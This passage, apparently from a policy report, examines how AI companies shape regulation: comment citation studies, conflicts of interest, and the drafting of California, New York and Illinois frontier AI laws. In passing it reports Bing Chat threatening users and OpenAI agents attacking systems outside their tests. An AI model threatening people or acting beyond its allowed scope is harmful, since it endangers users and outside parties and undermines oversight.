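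Other critics write faster and less formally. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's text and responded to it. He welcomed the company's open discussion of recursive self-improvement but thought it was not fully frank about the scale of the problem. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) attacked as self-serving a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in October.

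### How California wrote its report

California collected criticism more formally for a report it commissioned on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier safety bill, in 2024 and asked a group of outside experts for advice. The group released a draft in March 2025, invited public comments and published the final version in June. Critics could therefore object while the group was still working on the text, whereas Khan's comments came 16 days after OpenAI had published its blueprint.

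Anthropic responded to the California draft with a blog post in the week the draft appeared. The company praised the emphasis on transparency, particularly the idea that companies should disclose how they protect models from theft and test them for national security risks. It said that many of the recommendations matched what it and other developers already did. No law then required a developer to have a safety policy or publish its tests, and Anthropic thought governments could change this in a "light-touch" way. It also promised the group further feedback.

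In the post, Anthropic told the group where it stood but did little to test the draft, since it identified no mistakes and proposed no new wording. It also gave up little by supporting disclosure. A company that expected to struggle with the rules might have written a more useful comment, even if it was also more hostile.

Public comment has some of the weaknesses that Wagner found in agency rule-making, and the authors decide which objections to accept. But critics can at least object before the text is final. OpenAI invited comments on its industrial policy paper only when the paper was published. An AI company could copy California by releasing a draft first, then listing the main objections and saying which it had accepted.

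### Conflicts of interest outside the companies

Independent authors can have interests that are harder to see than a company's. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the 17 had commercial affiliations that their article did not list. One was Meta's vice president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai.

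The closest thing to a reply came before Casper and colleagues' paper. In October 2024, a note on the article disclosed that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and said the piece reflected only their personal views, but it did not name the companies. The authors had not kept their jobs secret, and a search would have turned up the connections, but few readers would look up all 17. A company policy paper is more open about its authors' affiliations.

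The five affiliations don't prove that anyone argued in bad faith. The other 12 authors signed the same article, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp. Their more important objection is to the argument itself, because if governments wait for strong evidence before they require companies to disclose anything, the evidence may stay inside the companies. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

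Fei-Fei Li, who helped lead the working group behind the California report, also co-founded World Labs and is one of the five authors Casper and colleagues named. Yet the group's emphasis on transparency is close to what Casper and colleagues want from governments. A disclosure of Li's company would have been useful to readers of the 2024 article, but they could not have judged from that disclosure whether the argument was right.

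Peer review doesn't remove these ties either. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading peer-reviewed AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. A journal that wanted expert reviewers for a paper on AI regulation would have to choose many of them from this group.

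Other independent work, such as preprints, often gets no more outside review than a company paper, and students edit most American law reviews. Khan's markup has no statement about funding, so readers have to look up the institute's donors. It also has at least one small mistake, which doesn't affect the analysis: the introduction dates the White House order to the day before OpenAI's blueprint, but a later comment dates it to the same day. Readers can easily verify Khan's strongest points because OpenAI's words are printed next to them, which matters more here than whether a referee approved the text.

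### Corrections and new versions

Companies keep better track of changes to their safety frameworks than to their proposals for governments. Khan's appendix lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Version numbers let critics identify exactly which text a company has broken or weakened. OpenAI did record a change to its Economic Blueprint in February 2025, but presented it as an addition, not a correction.

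OpenAI and Anthropic expected their 2026 proposals to change. OpenAI wrote that its blueprint was not meant as "the final word", and Anthropic said it was surer of some parts of its framework than others. OpenAI has since mostly developed its position in new papers, so it is hard to tell whether criticism has had any effect. In September, for instance, OpenAI asked Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Khan had objected in June that an evaluation is not really a gate if it can't stop a release. OpenAI may have been responding to critics like Khan, or to the incident with its own agents, or it may just have used a stronger word for the same plan. A second version of the blueprint, with the changes marked, would have shown Congress whether OpenAI now wanted CAISI to have the power to stop a release.

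## The evidence companies cite when they write to regulators

Readers of a company's proposal can at least check its sources. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a count of the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others had sent to American agencies. Each comment belongs to a docket, the file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. OpenAI's 2025 letter on the AI Action Plan is a comment of this kind.

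### How the researchers counted

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices, for eight terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets that closely concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets, from ten agencies, held 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, then removed copies of mass-campaign letters and any reports or articles that commenters had attached.

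The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the citations, and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About 81% of the footnotes and references it extracted were correct, and it found about 81% of those in the hand-marked comments. These errors would bias the comparison only if the model handled some groups' documents worse than others'.

Other software gave each organisation an industry code, and the researchers used the codes to sort the organisations into businesses, trade associations and coalitions, civil society groups, universities and government bodies. Individuals formed a sixth group. The software chose the right code in 84 of 100 test cases, though a wrong code could still put an organisation in the right group. The researchers also divided the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.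 Websites made up more than half of the 26,540 citations.

### Who cited what

Tran and colleagues compared the groups with rate ratios, which show how many sources one group cites for each source another group cites. They estimated that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources. The rate ratio for universities is 2.40, so a university comment of the same length would cite between nine and ten. The table compares each group with businesses, and an asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

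| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |

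Businesses relied mainly on websites. A typical business comment cited 83% fewer research articles than websites, and 94% fewer legal sources.

The paper gives two figures for how often universities cited research, 8.16 in a chart and 7.84 in the text. The 7.84 figure follows from the regression results in the appendix, so the chart probably comes from a slightly different version of the model. The difference hardly matters, because the margin of error runs from about 4.6 to 14.6. The same appendix also lists 26 dockets instead of 40, which is harder to explain.

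### Preprints and the commenters' own work

Tran and colleagues found that 41.9% of the 4,451 research citations in comments to regulators were to papers that were still preprints when the comment arrived. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but there was no clear difference between types of organisation after allowing for comment length and repeat commenters. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

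A good reason to cite preprints is that a finding about a particular model may be out of date by the time it has been peer reviewed. Suh, Bang and Han (2025) put the wait for peer review at six months to two years in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*.

Tran and colleagues say their 41.9% closely matches a result by Suh and Byrne, who found that preprint citations in "AI policy documents" rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The two figures probably measure different things. In an earlier version of that study, Suh and colleagues searched a database of academic publications for "AI" and "policy", and calculated the share that cited at least one preprint. If ten papers had 50 references each, and four of the papers cited one preprint each, the result would be 40%, although preprints would make up less than 1% of the references. The search may also have picked up technical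 papers, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

Governments may be more cautious than commenters about citing preprints. *Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (2020) examined policy documents about COVID-19 and found that they cited preprint servers less than the average source, even though preprints played a large part in spreading new research on the disease.

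Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's papers or web pages at least once. Thirty-eight of them made 54.8% of these self-citations, or about 55 each, while the others who cited themselves did so about four times each. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. No type of commenter clearly cited itself more than the rest in the AI comments. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to do so, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that food companies referred to their own evidence more than others did.

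When citing research articles, universities cited their own work most often, in 40.3% of cases, compared with 15.6% for businesses. One sentence in the paper's discussion lists businesses first, which contradicts the paper's own figures. But 64.1% of the research that businesses cited from their own staff was in preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. A regulator who relied on such a preprint would be trusting a company's account of its own work before any outside reviewer had approved it. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, 75 of them to preprints, and the researchers treat it as a lead for further study.

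### A test of information capture

Tran and colleagues conclude from these results that there is little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. Businesses cited fewer sources of every kind than any other group except individuals. If companies were overwhelming agencies with research papers, their citation counts should have been higher.

The comparison is less suited to testing Wagner's version of the theory, which concerns sheer volume, because it holds length constant and so can't show whether businesses write more. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies the expected number of citations by about 2.4. Universities also cite about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length, so a business that wrote twice as much as a university would cite about as many. The researchers also left out attached reports, which could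 contain much of the material businesses submit. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research on other rules for which organised interests filed massive comments, apparently to fill the record for later lawsuits.

The business group also covers far more than the large AI developers. A bank or a maker of medical devices would count in the same way as OpenAI. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta had each commented once on all 40 dockets, their 200 comments would be less than a third of the 709 in the business group. These five companies could therefore behave quite differently from the group average.

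A company that cites fewer sources may still know as much as one that cites more. A developer that describes how an unreleased model behaved in its own tests may have nothing to cite. If it cites a technical report on its own website, Tran and colleagues may count the report as a website, a category they treat as informal. They acknowledge that they don't know what the cited websites contain.

Trade associations cited legal sources at the highest rate of any group, 3.33 times that of businesses. A company can write a short letter about its experience and leave the legal argument to an association it helps fund, so counting company and association submissions separately makes industry's case look less well supported than it is.

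The results make it less likely that businesses in general overwhelm AI regulators with research. They are also embarrassing for an industry that often asks for evidence-based policy, as Tran and colleagues point out. They don't show whether a few developers gain influence from information that only they have.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

Tran and colleagues interpret the differences using two roles from Roger Pielke's 2007 book on science and politics. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice, while an honest broker presents evidence that widens it. When asked whether CAISI should be able to block a model, an advocate might cite only the dangers of giving officials a veto. A broker would set out licences, binding tests, audits and voluntary schemes, with the evidence on each.

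Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because these groups cited every type of source two to three times as often as businesses did. They class businesses as issue advocates. Universities and government bodies are closer to the "science arbiter", who answers factual questions within their expertise.

The data do not fully support these labels. A campaign group could cite 40 papers, laws and official reports that all support a ban, while a company could cite three sources and describe several workable options. Anthropic's framework lists several ways to limit an agency's power to block a model, so on that question it is closer to an honest broker than a count of its sources would suggest. The researchers concede that they did not record which policy options a comment supported, yet they call the business pattern "clear evidence" of advocacy.

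### What comments change

Many of the AI dockets have not produced a binding rule, so Tran and colleagues could not test whether citations influenced anyone. Evidence on influence has to come from other fields.

An agency may cite a company's comment in a final rule without following it. According to Tran and colleagues, Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record they can defend in court. The law encourages the practice because, as Levin (2025) explains, the Supreme Court now treats considering and responding to significant comments as a procedural duty.

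Several studies find that businesses influence regulations more than other commenters do. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the commenters.

*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced changes in 25 corporate governance rules to the letters that the Securities and Exchange Commission cited when it explained them. Letters from listed companies received 69.4% more citations than letters from academics. They also led to more changes in the direction their writers wanted, and this held whether or not the researchers controlled for the letters' length and sophistication. Du and colleagues suspect that the commission pays more attention to commenters who can afford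 to sue. This makes it harder to infer AI companies' influence from the evidence they cite, since they might cite little and still get their way. The changes did not obviously help the companies' owners either. When a final rule adopted changes that favoured managers and cited a company's letter in support, the company's shares fell by about 0.7% over three days, relative to the market.

Fan and Yao were more sceptical in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026). They tracked changes to individual obligations, such as deadlines, exemptions and reporting duties, in 36 selected Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings that drew about 70,000 comments. Most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Within a single rulemaking, the type of commenter was not clearly related to how an obligation changed.

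Both findings can be true. Du and colleagues looked only at changes that the commission linked to letters, while Fan and Yao looked at every revision, including those that came from the agency's staff, the White House or a private meeting. Even if comments seldom have an effect, listed companies could win more often than academics when comments do have one. The type of request also matters. According to *When Will They Listen?*, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules, but were much more willing to clarify wording than to change substance.

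Comments may have more influence before an agency drafts a rule, which is the stage most relevant to AI. In *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, Naughton, Schmid and colleagues examined 36 transport rules that began with an early call for views, and argued that commenters at that stage help set the agenda. A company that answers a request for information on AI could influence which problems an agency tries to solve, and comparing the draft rule with the final one would not reveal that influence.

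Companies can also lobby while the White House budget office reviews a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules submitted for this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

### Scoring company papers

Researchers could also use software to compare the proposals themselves. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI policies on safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. These five goals divide into 31 more specific topics, such as whistleblower protection. The tool works as follows:

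1. It cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words.
2. A language model turns each passage, and the definition of each topic, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The tool measures how similar every passage is to every topic, and keeps the best match for each topic.
4. It combines the matches into a score for each goal, giving some topics more weight. Testing, for example, makes up 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection 10%.

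The researchers' tool gives the EU's AI Act 61.4 out of 100 for safety and 52.9 for national security. For 73 of 91 model policies, the highest score matched the category in which the researchers had placed the policy. This is a fairly easy test, because they had used the same policies to help design the categories. They then tried the tool on 883 other documents from the AGORA database, but left out those written by private companies.

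Anyone could run the tool on a company policy paper, since the code is public. It might show that a new version of a company's plan devotes more attention to national security. But it measures whether a topic is present and doesn't measure what the author wants done about it. OpenAI says CAISI should not be able to block a release, while Anthropic suggests an agency might have that power, but the two statements use similar words and would probably get similar scores. Because the tool keeps only the best match, a company could also raise its score by adding one well-written paragraph on each topic.

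Chatbots are not a simple substitute. When Carvão and colleagues scored the EU's Digital Markets Act, their tool gave it 50.3 on antitrust and 39.2 on industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave it 100 and 2.5. An analyst who used Claude to score Anthropic's proposals would also be relying on Anthropic's own product to evaluate them.

Counting sources by hand is cruder, but it quickly indicates how far a company relies on its own work. Most footnotes in Anthropic's economic framework cite outside work, while Altman's 2023 testimony relies mainly on OpenAI's own. The two texts have different purposes, and a witness describing OpenAI's safety practices will naturally cite OpenAI. Self-citation is a bigger problem for claims about the wider world, such as how AI investment affects economic growth. Readers also have to check which claims the sources support, because a paper can cite many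 outside sources for background but rely on a few internal ones for its main argument.

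## From company proposals to state laws

A company can win an argument with officials without citing any evidence, so its influence is easier to trace in the text of laws. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for frontier developers. Companies lobbied, testified or sent in edits while legislators were working on these laws. A company probably influenced a clause if four things are true:

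- The company proposed it before legislators did.
- The law's wording or numbers closely match the proposal.
- Officials or drafting records name the company as the source.
- Other bills, laws and companies were not already using the same clause.

Even a clause that met all four conditions might be a good one. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that a rule isn't proof of regulatory capture just because it matches an industry's wishes, since it can also suit the public. A critic would also have to show that the industry's efforts moved the rule away from the public interest. People disagree about what the public interest requires of AI developers, but comparing a bill's drafts at least shows which way the bill moved.

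### SB 1047

The best-documented case of a company changing a frontier safety bill is SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that never became law. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, and file a statement of compliance with the state's attorney general. Developers that did not comply could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, NDTV reported.

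On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The bill left the committee in August with many of the changes Anthropic wanted but without many others. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but wasn't certain.

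Wiener confirmed the connection. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) quoted him as saying he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. One change, made partly on Anthropic's advice, removed a planned government body to oversee AI, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The request therefore came before the amendments, and both sides acknowledged it. The amendments weakened the state's power over AI laboratories but won cautious support from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated.

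OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He also said the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing" (*OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*).

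Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. OpenAI had lobbied him to veto it, but so many technology companies, start-ups and investors opposed the bill that it is hard to say how much OpenAI's opposition mattered. Newsom's stated reason also differed from OpenAI's. He objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

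### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which also uses computing power to decide which models it covers, so size can't have been his only objection to the earlier bill. The new law also required much less of developers. The expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto had already published its final report in June 2025. Anthropic credited the group with the principle of "trust but verify", which SB 53 puts into practice through disclosure.

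Anthropic published its own transparency proposal on 7 July, and Assembly committees were already considering SB 53 that month. The dates are too close together to show whether the proposal influenced the bill or the bill influenced the proposal, so comparing the individual duties in each is a better guide. The table takes its description of the bill from *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025), which appeared shortly before the legislature passed the bill.

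| | SB 53 | Anthropic's July 2025 proposal | Earlier examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one | The same | Company frameworks since 2023; SB 1047; New York's RAISE bill |
| Report on each new model | Due before release | The same, as a "system card" | System cards that companies published voluntarily |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | None | SB 1047; New York's RAISE bill, with a 72-hour deadline |
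| Whistleblowers | New protections and anonymous channels for reporting | A ban on lying about compliance, so that existing protections apply | SB 1047 |
| Revenue threshold | $500 million a year | About $100 million, as one example | None in New York's RAISE bill, which used computing costs |

Companies led on safety frameworks, but more through their own practice than through Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and by July 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar documents. Legislators had been trying to make such plans compulsory since SB 1047, and in June 2025, a few weeks before Anthropic's proposal, the New York legislature passed a bill requiring them. SB 53's provisions on incident reports and whistleblowers followed earlier bills and went further than Anthropic had asked.

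SB 53 also influenced Anthropic. The company's 2026 framework used a 15-day deadline, a $500 million revenue threshold and the term "critical safety incident", all of which were already in the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic summarised its July 2025 proposal as including a ban on punishing employees who raise concerns, although the proposal had not included one.

Companies had more visible success in getting provisions of SB 53 removed or weakened. Late amendments cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed outside audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Under the relaxed reporting rules, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) only if the theft caused death or injury. An earlier warning might have helped officials prevent that harm.

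The amendments came after technology lobbyists complained to Wiener. The newspaper requested documents about his office's contact with industry, but Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials cited an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The public record therefore does not show which company, if any, asked for a particular cut.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told a reporter that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken SB 53. Calvin is not a neutral source, since Encode sponsored the bill and OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on it. But OpenAI's later account is also incomplete. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported", but the San Francisco Public Press reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI may have come to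 support it after it became law.

### New York's RAISE Act

In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), New York Assembly member Alex Bores said he had sent a first draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to all the major developers in August 2024. They returned it with edits, and he collected more on a second draft in December and on the published bill in March 2025. Even after this consultation, the bill that passed in June was considerably stricter than SB 53.

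New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the text of the RAISE Act with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After negotiations, she signed the bill on 19 December, and its sponsors introduced the agreed amendment in January.

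| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Agreed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | Developers may not release them | No ban |
| Companies covered | Chosen by the cost of computing | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Always reported | Reported only if it leads to death or injury |

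New York's wording closely matches California's SB 53 rather than a company's proposal. By the San Francisco Public Press's count, the provisions taken from SB 53 were about 95% the same. This shows that New York copied California, but not why. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also wanted the leading technology states to share one benchmark. That is a reasonable aim, but a stricter common benchmark would have required California to change its law too.

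There is some direct evidence that industry pressure mattered. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He thought both governors worried that their states would lose a share of the AI economy if the laws were too strict. Lehane has reason to exaggerate his company's lobbying success, and a spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions. Hochul's office did not comment.

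The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said the governor's office had insisted on California's approach and that venture capitalists had pushed hard during the negotiations. Frontier developers and investors in AI start-ups have different interests, so his account is stronger evidence that industry influenced the law than that OpenAI did. Of the 79 letters the legislature had received, 73 backed the original bill.

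Of the three state laws, New York's comes closest to meeting Carpenter's standard. After industry campaigned for the change, the bill moved a long way from the version legislators passed in June towards what industry wanted. Critics would still have to show that the June version was better for the public. A ban on releasing unsafe models would protect people only if New York could recognise an unsafe model, and the state had no office for this at the time.

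The sponsors also won back the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Hochul had proposed replacing with California's 15-day deadline. They secured a new state office for AI and a requirement that developers describe their safety measures in "detail", according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Bores said this proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling" that some in the industry had claimed.

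### Illinois and "reverse federalism"

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Nguyen, in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, linked the request mainly to SB 1047, although Newsom had already vetoed it. By May 2026, with federal legislation stalled, OpenAI's Lehane was presenting similar laws across states as a route to a national standard. He said that the large Democratic states were always going to regulate AI and that the only question was what rules they would choose.

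Lehane told Politico that he had modelled this plan on the technology industry's lobbying on data privacy, which had persuaded many states to pass nearly identical laws while Congress did nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. The Illinois AI law doesn't give individuals a new right to sue either, but Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly to reduce public opposition to AI.

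OpenAI named the strategy after much of it had already happened. In February, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) described the alignment of the two laws in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* and attributed it to Hochul's negotiations. Even Calvin, who thought OpenAI had helped to weaken both laws, considered its lobbying before Illinois "extremely reactive and haphazard". OpenAI probably opposed the stricter bills one at a time and then saw the advantage of having similar laws.

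In April 2026, OpenAI endorsed Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. A legal expert called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI told the Illinois Senate the following month that it did not support the liability shield and that it had backed the bill because it would help states coordinate. The company then joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, a much stronger bill.

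Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explained that it uses the same basic template as SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. All three laws apply their strictest duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Illinois kept New York's 72-hour deadline and added annual independent audits, which will start in January 2028.

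The audit requirement is the best test of OpenAI's influence in Illinois, and the evidence suggests that OpenAI followed the legislators. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after industry opposition. SB 315 already required audits when OpenAI endorsed it in May, and on 2 June OpenAI asked Congress for annual audits. Calvin had expected the company to push for a law without them. TechNet, an industry group, objected to legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Fatima Faisal Khan found the same problem in OpenAI's federal blueprint.

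The sponsors presented the law as a response to danger and federal inaction. Representative Daniel Didech mentioned an AI-inspired mass shooting and the use of AI in an attack on a water utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He also compared the law to the safeguards that governments built for cars and air travel. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, called it a huge step forward but said a developer could follow its own safety plan perfectly, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

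All three laws let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as those in its own law. Congress could still override this condition.

A week after Pritzker signed the law, Lehane said other states should copy its requirements for published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that other requirements could lead to "policy creep". He also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified systems. This would spare developers from repeating similar tests in several states, and it would also discourage states from filling the gap Wisor had identified.

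### Four California bills

OpenAI soon became more flexible. On 9 September 2026, it endorsed four more California bills and said it still wanted states to align their laws but not to freeze their requirements. All four bills became law that month:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI systems. Newsom signed it on 9 September.
- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, with rules on their independence. He signed it the same day.
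- SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to protect children and teenagers through age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls. He signed it on 10 September.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to follow federal screening standards. It was among the bills listed on 30 September in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

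These endorsements can't have changed what the legislature passed, because OpenAI announced them after the votes. For example, LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that SB 813 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 67–6 on 30 August. OpenAI's support could have influenced only the governor, and for two of the bills it came on the day he signed them. OpenAI may have had more influence on SB 1119, since it had announced its support for that bill earlier and promoted similar protections for teenagers. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that chatbot operators could be liable under the law if they fail to act, so OpenAI supported a bill that could cost it money.

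The support for independent assessors is still informative because not everyone in the industry shared it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because it feared they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state technical reviews in July. In September, it still preferred federal assessments but said California could help establish the rules until Congress acted.

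SB 813 also changed a great deal before OpenAI endorsed it. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would then have protected developers from some lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become such a body. Industry groups and consumers' lawyers opposed that version. Newsom's office described the 2026 version simply as a framework for independent assessors, which OpenAI could support without sharing Fathom's interest in becoming a certifier.

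California's SB 813 and AB 1405 mainly regulate auditors, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". A separate law would have to require frontier developers to hire these auditors. Illinois already has such a law, and California's new rules could help supply the qualified auditors that Illinois will need in 2028.

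### Why OpenAI changed its position

By 2026 OpenAI was asking for much of what SB 1047 had contained. Salvaggio pointed this out in April, using the company's industrial policy paper. The resemblance is clearer in its later proposals for frontier safety:

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | OpenAI's proposals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Required before release | Published frameworks and risk assessments |
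| Outside audits | Required | Required every year |
| Incident reports | Required | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included |
| Public access to computing | A state computing cluster, CalCompute | Wider access to AI |
| Legal responsibility | A duty of "reasonable care", with lawsuits and civil penalties | Accountability for "severe harms", without a clear definition |
| Level of government | State | Federal, with similar state laws until Congress acts |

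OpenAI now asked for even more in one respect, mandatory federal testing before a model's release. The biggest remaining differences concern who enforces the rules and what happens when a developer causes harm. Salvaggio suggested a sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 mainly because it was a state bill or because of its details. That fits the company's 2024 letter, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI later supported state audits.

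Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI was supporting some bills it had not previously endorsed because of a "recent jump in capabilities". He cited evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research and said mandatory rules were now needed. Anthropic gave a similar reason for moving from disclosure to binding tests. The explanation is plausible, because both companies know a great deal about what their models can do and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked systems outside their tests.

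OpenAI's interests had changed too. In 2024 it might have stopped state regulation altogether. After SB 53 and RAISE became law, it had to prepare to comply with both. Another law on the same template would add little to the cost of compliance, but a very different one could add a lot. Support for regulation might also make the public more willing to accept AI, as Lehane acknowledged.

The timing helps separate these explanations. OpenAI disavowed the Illinois liability shield about a month after endorsing the bill that contained it, and public criticism explains the quick reversal better than new capabilities do. OpenAI gave up little influence with its September endorsements, since the legislature had already passed the bills. But it supported the Illinois audits before the legislative session ended, while TechNet was still objecting to them. A company that only wanted to keep state laws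 uniform would have preferred the weaker California version.

A frontier safety bill under consideration in Massachusetts may provide better evidence of whether OpenAI has changed its views or only its tactics. The company says it supports the independent audits in the bill. If it keeps supporting them while legislators could still remove them, a real change in its views will seem more likely.

### Who wrote the standard

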